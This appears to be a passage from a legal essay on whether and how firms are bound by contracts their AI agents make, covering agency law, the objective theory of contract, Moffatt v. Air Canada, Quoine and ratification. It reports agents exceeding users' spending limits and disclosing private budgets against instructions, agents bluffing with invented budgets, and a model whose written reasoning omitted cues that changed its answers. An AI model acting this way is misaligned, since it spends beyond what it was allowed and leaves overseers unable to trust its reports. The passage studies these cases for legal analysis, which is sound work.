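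In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the post office would have charged $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do this, because implied authority covers reasonable ways of carrying out an instruction. If so, an assistant who paid for the delivery can claim the money back. An assistant who exceeds that authority may lose the right to reimbursement and can become personally liable. An AI agent that chose the same courier would have no money of its own to recover, and the prospect of a lawsuit would not deter it. Models receive negative scores for poor results during training, but Desai and Riedl warn against equating these scores with the penalties people fear.

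They still find agency law useful, as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". For instance, a human who buys for an undisclosed principal becomes a party to the contract, so the seller can at least hold that person to it. Software cannot become a party, which makes it more important for the seller to know whom the software is buying for. Developers may handle disclosure better than the law does with people, because they can build a program to disclose its principal every time. Sellers can also set limits through their ordering interfaces, since an AI agent can buy nothing unless the seller's systems accept the order.

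*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want when their instructions are incomplete. It also argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties who deal with AI agents. Developers can work on these problems without concluding that software consents to anything. Seng and Tan (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* that the question of legal agency can wait until someone demonstrates "strong AI", a machine that really has a mind, because the instrumentality principle handles the present problems.

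### Toomey's zombie contracts

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, thinks the argument for AI assent shows a flaw in the objective theory. He argues by reductio, assuming the theory and drawing out a consequence that he expects readers to reject. The title refers to zombies in the philosophical sense, beings that behave exactly like people but have no inner experience.

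Hoffman, another contracts scholar, sets out the example in a commentary, *Agentic...Zombies?* One language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and a second replies, "You got a deal!" Neither is connected to anybody's business. A reasonable onlooker would take the words for an offer and an acceptance. If outward signs are all that matter, the two models have made a contract and a court should spend public money enforcing it, a result Toomey considers absurd.

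Toomey gives two reasons, the first of which concerns meaning. Some philosophers hold that words mean what a speaker is trying to communicate, and according to Toomey, language models are not trying to communicate anything. Others think that a sentence has a literal meaning whatever its speaker had in mind. But Toomey argues that even they accept that a string of words must have some intentional source to count as communication, so if clouds happened to form an English sentence, nobody would have said anything.

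The other reason is that enforcement would serve no purpose. Scholars justify contract law as respecting people's autonomy, protecting those who rely on promises, supporting relationships, or making use of what markets reveal. Toomey argues that all these justifications ultimately depend on the mental states of persons, so the state would have no reason to enforce the widget messages even if they had a literal meaning. He concludes that courts value outward signs only as evidence of real agreement.

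That reading of the objective test comes from Solan's *Contract as Agreement* (2007). Solan thinks textbooks have built a general theory on one kind of case. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), Embry threatened to quit his job in the busy season unless he got another one-year contract. His superior answered, "Go ahead, you're all right," and later denied having promised anything. A Missouri appeals court held that such words can bind the speaker, whatever he privately meant, if a reasonable person would take them as a promise.

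Solan adds two cases that textbooks tend to leave out. Courts enforce a deal when both sides believe they have one, and do not when neither side does, regardless of what a reasonable outsider would have thought. The outsider's view matters when the two sides understood the words differently, as in *Embry*. Solan gives two reasons for holding the speaker to the ordinary meaning in that situation. The ordinary meaning is usually good evidence of what the speaker intended, and holding the speaker to it prevents them from backing out after the other side has reasonably understood the words as a promise, a principle Solan calls "formation estoppel".

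Under this scheme, the widget exchange creates no contract if language models have no beliefs, because neither model believes that it has a deal. This supports Toomey's result but makes the reductio less damaging to existing law, because, as Hoffman points out with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, courts do not apply the extreme theory that it refutes.

The reductio also does not prove that the objective test is only about evidence. Linarelli had considered and rejected that reading, reasoning that the test determines whether a contract exists, not merely how to prove one. In *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, Cohen finds four objective theories in the cases, only one of which is evidentiary. One can therefore reject the widget contract and still think that outward conduct sometimes matters for reasons other than proof.

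### How much of the argument survives

Hoffman is "basically with Toomey on the theory" but thinks the widget case is too easy. He first objects that Toomey does not deal properly with the statutes. UETA and the federal E-SIGN Act apply without regard to an AI system's mental states, and Hoffman reads them as attributing the system's actions to its deployer. Toomey calls that attribution a fiction that needs its own justification. Hoffman answers that the fiction is useful because it identifies the human responsible for an automated deal. This is a good answer for deployed AI agents, but it does not apply to the original example, because UETA § 14 concerns "electronic agents of the parties" and the two language models in the example are not acting for any party.

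Hoffman also objects that real disputes will nearly always have people behind the software. Toomey does allow for automated trading, in which two humans can agree to be bound by whatever a program produces and a court then enforces the humans' agreement. This works for traders who have signed up to a common system, but less well for a firm that sends an AI agent to find suppliers and settle terms, because the firm has authorized the agent but never agreed with the supplier to accept the result.

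Hoffman sees obvious reasons to enforce in such cases. The supplier may already have shipped the widgets. And if firms could defend themselves by saying "my agent did it, not me," they would deploy AI agents more recklessly and disclaim more of what the agents did. Air Canada tried something similar in a 2024 Canadian case, arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Hoffman thinks Toomey's framework allows this kind of argument. That is slightly unfair, because Toomey would not hold a chatbot responsible for anything, but attributing a promise to nobody helps the customer little more than attributing it to the chatbot.

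Toomey's argument about meaning does not carry over well to deployed systems. A firm connects a language model to its sales inbox in order to communicate, whereas nobody arranges clouds for that purpose. For those who believe in literal meaning, the firm's decision may be enough to give the words an intentional source. The stricter view, that words mean only what a speaker was trying to convey, is harder to satisfy when the model offers a warranty that nobody at the firm had in mind. But contract law does not apply that view strictly even to people. If it did, Embry's claim would have failed if his superior had proved that he never meant to make a promise.

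The argument about purpose is right about the widget exchange, though perhaps for a simpler reason than the models' lack of minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* lists several leading accounts of contract law's purpose, including keeping promises, not harming others, and encouraging efficient investment and exchange. None of these purposes applies to two models with no widgets, no money and no plans. If one model acts for a factory and the other for a shop, a broken deal can harm somebody and disrupt trade. These purposes still concern people, as Toomey insists, but they do not require anyone to have thought about that particular sale.

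The remaining claim is that convincing words are not enough when there is nobody behind them. This is a serious objection to treating an AI system's output as its own assent, but a much weaker objection to holding its deployer to the deal. Solan's account suggests a compromise for deals the deployer never intended. He argues that when someone makes a promise inadvertently, and realizes the mistake before the other side has relied on it much, awarding the full profit of the bargain may be too generous. A court could then hold a deployer to its AI agent's unexpected promise but award the other side less than it would for a deliberate one.

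## How the views decide disputes over contracts made by AI agents

The question of whose assent an AI agent expressed matters most when the agent has exceeded its instructions. Suppose a firm tells its AI agent to buy up to 1,000 widgets at no more than $1.00 each. Overnight, the agent bargains with a seller by email and accepts 1,200 widgets at $1.10 each, for a total of $1,320, though the firm had meant to spend at most $1,000. The seller's terms also include an indemnity clause, which requires the firm to cover the seller's losses if someone sues the seller over the widgets. The next morning, the firm refuses to pay.

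No American court appears to have decided a case like this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. The closest ruling since then is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which was about access to computers. Perplexity compared its Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, and Amazon compared it to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between the two comparisons, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The results below for the widget purchase are therefore inferences from existing rules.

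### The widget purchase under each view

If the AI agent is a tool, its email saying "agreed" is the firm's email. The firm owes $1,320 and has given the indemnity. The firm's instruction to the agent was private, like a note a bidder writes to herself before an auction. The firm can still raise the ordinary defenses of contract law, for example that the seller knew the acceptance was a mistake.

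The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a related theory by a writer named Oliver, who argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts thereby makes an "open offer" to deal on whatever terms the program offers. This avoids asking what software intends or believes. But it infers a lot from the decision to deploy the program, since a seller who learns that a firm has a purchasing program would hardly conclude that the firm will buy any quantity at any price.

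If a court applied agency rules by analogy, it would start with actual authority. A human buyer with the same instruction could not reasonably believe that the firm wanted 1,200 widgets at $1.10. With software, it is unclear what should replace the legal agent's belief. Gervais and Nay's theory implies that the court should ask how a reasonable human would have read the instruction. Hinojosa's student article *The Bot Gave Away the Store* instead equates actual authority with the protocols and scripts given to the program.

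Both tests put the widget purchase outside the AI agent's authority, but they could give different results if the firm had also given the agent a payment account that allowed orders up to $5,000. A court that looked at technical permissions might then find authority for the whole purchase. The human reading seems better here, because employers often give employees company cards with limits far above what an errand requires.

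The indemnity is harder because the instruction doesn't mention it. Authority to buy normally includes authority to accept a seller's usual terms. If buyers in the trade routinely give such indemnities, the AI agent could have had authority to agree to one in an order for 1,000 widgets at $1.00. Its authority to promise to pay for the seller's own carelessness would be more doubtful.

If the AI agent lacked actual authority, the seller needs to show apparent authority, which depends on what the firm did. If the firm had told the seller that its AI agent would handle orders, the seller could reasonably treat 1,200 widgets as routine, and the secret ceiling would matter no more than the Edison company's secret payment rule did. If the seller had only emails from an address on the firm's domain, it would be in much the same position as CSX. The AI agent's statement "I am authorized to spend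 up to $5,000" would not help the seller, because apparent authority cannot rest on the agent's own statements.

Under the tool view, by contrast, that sentence is the firm's own statement to the seller that it will spend up to $5,000. A court would therefore have to choose between the views before deciding whether the sentence was evidence against the firm.

If mindless output is not assent, the emails made no contract. There would be no contract even if the AI agent had obeyed its instruction and bought 900 widgets at $0.95. Toomey would enforce the deal if the two firms had agreed beforehand to be bound by what the software produced. A manager who unpacks and uses the widgets might also assent by that conduct, or at least owe their reasonable value. But an American court would have trouble adopting this view, because UETA § 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract that no individual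 has reviewed.

| Facts | AI agent as a tool | Agency rules by analogy | Mindless output is no assent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 widgets at $0.95 | Firm bound | Firm bound, through actual authority | No contract from the emails |
| 1,200 at $1.10, after the firm told the seller to deal with its AI agent | Firm bound | Firm probably bound, through apparent authority | No contract from the emails |
| 1,200 at $1.10, and the firm told the seller nothing | Firm bound, if the seller can prove whose AI agent it was | Firm not bound, unless it later accepts the deal | No contract from the emails |
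| 1,200 at $1.10, and the seller knew the AI agent had made an error | Firm probably not bound | Firm not bound, unless it later accepts the deal | No contract from the emails |

### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the case lawyers most often cite for holding companies to their software's statements. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found for Moffatt. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* gives the award as $812.02.

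The tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to shift responsibility to the chatbot, saying the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". That sounds like the tool view. Mik cites the case to support her doubts about apparent authority, because the tribunal treated the airline and its chatbot as one entity. In an email discussion among lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the English barrister Hoyle (2024) argued that the airline would lose even if the chatbot were a separate person, because putting it on the website gave it apparent authority to answer customers' questions.

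The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require assent, so it did not need to decide between these theories. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defense failed because it never submitted the relevant part as evidence.

The difference matters because negligence requires carelessness, whereas a contract binds even a careful party. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have escaped liability for negligence. A negligence claim would also help the widget seller less than a contract claim, because the seller might recover the cost of a wasted shipment but probably not the profit on the sale. *Moffatt* may not even involve AI, since McMillan points out that the chatbot could have been following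 a script. Although the case is good evidence that a tribunal will not let a company avoid liability by blaming its chatbot, it is weak evidence about contract formation.

### What the seller knew

Hinojosa would generally hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, but describes a customer who went too far. According to a Reddit post of February 2026, the customer spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to create a discount and then raise it to 80%. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the owner cancelled it and refunded the deposit. Gilbert + Tobin mention an American who got a car dealer's chatbot to sell him a new car for a dollar. Neither customer could reasonably have believed that the business wanted the deal, so neither would have a good claim under the tool view or agency rules.

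The seller should have asked about a price of $11.00. A price of $1.10 is much less suspicious, and if widgets usually sell for about that much, the seller has no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law proposed a rule for such cases in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. As Gilbert + Tobin summarize it, a deployer is not responsible for an action if it could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known this. The widget buyer might fail the first part of that test, because overspending is a known fault of AI agents. In a study that Gilbert + Tobin describe, AI agents shopping for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum price in 10% of cases, and in closer to 20% when the budget was in the middle range.

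The AI agents in that study also routinely revealed their users' private budget limits, despite instructions not to. Suppose the widget buyer's AI agent had written "our limit is $1.00" before it accepted $1.10. Under agency rules, the seller now has reason to think the AI agent may lack authority and ought to check. Under the tool view, the firm itself stated a limit and then agreed to pay more, as people do when they haggle. The message is also weak evidence of a real limit, since the AI agents in Gervais and Nay's negotiation experiment invented budget ceilings as a bluff.

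The seller's knowledge is harder to establish if its side of the bargaining was also automated and nobody read the messages. A Singapore court faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by program. A technical fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, and B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance. The fault also triggered forced trades from other customers' accounts, and the programs for those accounts took the best price on the exchange, which was B2C2's fallback. The trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, in B2C2's favor.

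Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that human traders would have noticed the mistake, and that the court should treat the programs as legal agents and attribute their "knowledge" to the people who used them. The court refused because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and had done exactly what they were programmed to do. The relevant knowledge was therefore the programmer's, and B2C2's trades remained binding.

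In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman thinks *Quoine* was relatively easy because the program was deterministic, so a court could check the programmer's knowledge against the program itself. Whoever set up the widget seller's language model knew nothing about this buyer. Under UETA § 15, the seller has received a message even if no individual is aware of it, but receiving it doesn't mean understanding it. Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. His test would suit AI agents better than the majority's because it doesn't require a programmer to have foreseen the deal.

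### Ratification and the 12,000 purchases

Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorized deal is also bound, as if the principal had authorized it from the start. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduces a 2026 paper in which Hoffman and the association's president, Bridget McCormack, warn that courts will handle AI agents with doctrines not designed for them, such as ratification, their leading example.

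*Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, a podcast episode from the American Arbitration Association, describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose AI agent handles routine purchasing. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a broad indemnity clause favoring the suppliers. Over one weekend it completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. McCormack says that by the time anyone notices, the company has ratified most of the deals, although no human has read the terms. Hoffman expects the doctrine of willful blindness, which denies people the benefit of ignorance they chose, to be an obstacle to the defense "I didn't know."

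Under § 4.06 of the Restatement (Third), ratification generally does not bind someone who was unaware of material facts, and an indemnity repeated across thousands of contracts is surely material. But a comment to that section lets a court find that a principal assumed the risk of ignorance if it knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, and went ahead without investigating. A manufacturer that lets software accept any supplier's terms, and never has anybody check a sample, risks being bound under that comment. A manufacturer that had restricted the software to approved terms, and had no sign that the restriction had failed, has a much stronger case against ratification.

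The suppliers might answer that the manufacturer knew about the clause because the AI agent processed it. But if a court counted everything in the software's records as the manufacturer's knowledge, the manufacturer would ratify every unauthorized term by taking delivery, and the knowledge requirement would have no effect.

Once a company lawyer finds the clause, accepting more goods under the same contracts looks like a knowing choice. The manufacturer also cannot keep the goods and strike out the clause, because § 4.07 requires it to ratify the whole transaction or none of it. In the widget case, an accountant who pays the $1,320 invoice can see the excess quantity and price, but not the indemnity. Whether the payment ratifies the deal would depend on whether a reasonable buyer who noticed the overspending would have read the terms.

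None of this arises if the AI agent is a tool, because the manufacturer was already bound on Saturday. In a fast-moving business, agency rules may differ from the tool view in practice only by giving a deployer a few days to notice a bad deal and object.

### Bound to what?

Hoffman separates whether a party is bound from what it is bound to. Suppose the widget buyer is bound, and the indemnity covers "claims arising from the widgets". A pallet of widgets then falls on a worker in the seller's warehouse. The words could be read to include or exclude that accident, and the objective theory may not settle which reading is right.

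The parties may disagree about which document governs. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, lists terms from the merchant, the marketplace, the AI agent's platform and the payment provider that could all apply to one purchase. In another of Hoffman and McCormack's scenarios, the lawyers end up with published terms, negotiated changes, the AI agents' logs and the platform's configuration, but no standard rule for deciding which is the final agreement. Some terms may be unenforceable even if the deployer is bound. Patel notes that courts usually uphold standard online terms because the user had a chance to read them, an argument that is weaker when only an AI agent went through the checkout. Hoffman and McCormack also imagine an AI agent accepting a warranty disclaimer that would be unenforceable despite assent because it violates federal consumer law.

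When a contract's words are ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the negotiators understood them to mean. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a contract for cotton arriving on the ship *Peerless* failed because two ships had that name and each side meant a different one. Hoffman worries that such cases, where neither meaning is more reasonable than the other, could become common between AI agents that have no past dealings or shared trade usage to help a court choose.

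Hoffman points out that an AI agent's logs contain two kinds of evidence. The first is a record of the instructions people gave the agent, the permissions it had, the tools it used and the commitments it made. This record is good evidence of authority, and in the widget case it would prove the $1.00 ceiling. But it would not defeat apparent authority, because the seller never saw the record.

The other is the AI agent's own account of why it acted, which Hoffman considers much less reliable. He cites a 2025 Anthropic test in which cues planted in questions changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, but the model mentioned the cue in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An AI agent might likewise accept an indemnity because of a phrase on the seller's website, and then write that it had compared delivery dates. That model is now old, and later ones may disclose such cues more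 often, but Hoffman warns that incentives can also lead a model to leave reasoning out of its visible text. Asking the AI agent afterwards is no better, because it composes a new explanation each time.

Hoffman drafts a contract clause that follows this distinction. It bars the parties from using prompts, logs or reasoning to show what a term means, but lets them use this material to show fraud or settle a dispute about authority. The clause could not bind a deployer who denies that there was a contract, so a court would have to decide that question first.

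The contract itself may be better evidence of its meaning than anything the AI agent says about it. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts, described an event that would trigger it, and asked readers to predict the term. Ordinary people were right about half the time and practicing lawyers 59% of the time. Language models that saw only the rest of the contract were right 88% of the time, though only about 60% when the parties had chosen something unusual. A court could ask several models how the widget indemnity treats warehouse accidents and weigh their answers as evidence. But in the test contracts, the parties had written the term that the models were trying to predict. If two AI agents never considered warehouse accidents, there may be no agreed answer to recover, and a model would then be predicting what most widget contracts provide.

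Fixing the terms in advance is easier. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026) describes an open technical standard for doing so, which the association runs with the company Integra Ledger. Before committing, an AI agent retrieves the terms for the transaction and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The system records the fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later recalculate the fingerprint from its copy to prove which terms applied.

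The association states that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable, and McCormack says that it does not address model mistakes or an AI agent's lack of authority. In the widget case, the protocol would prove that the indemnity was among the terms the AI agent accepted, but not that the firm had allowed the agent to accept them. It might also weaken the firm's position on ratification, because if the firm had the clause in its files when it paid for the widgets, it would find it harder to say that it didn't know about it.
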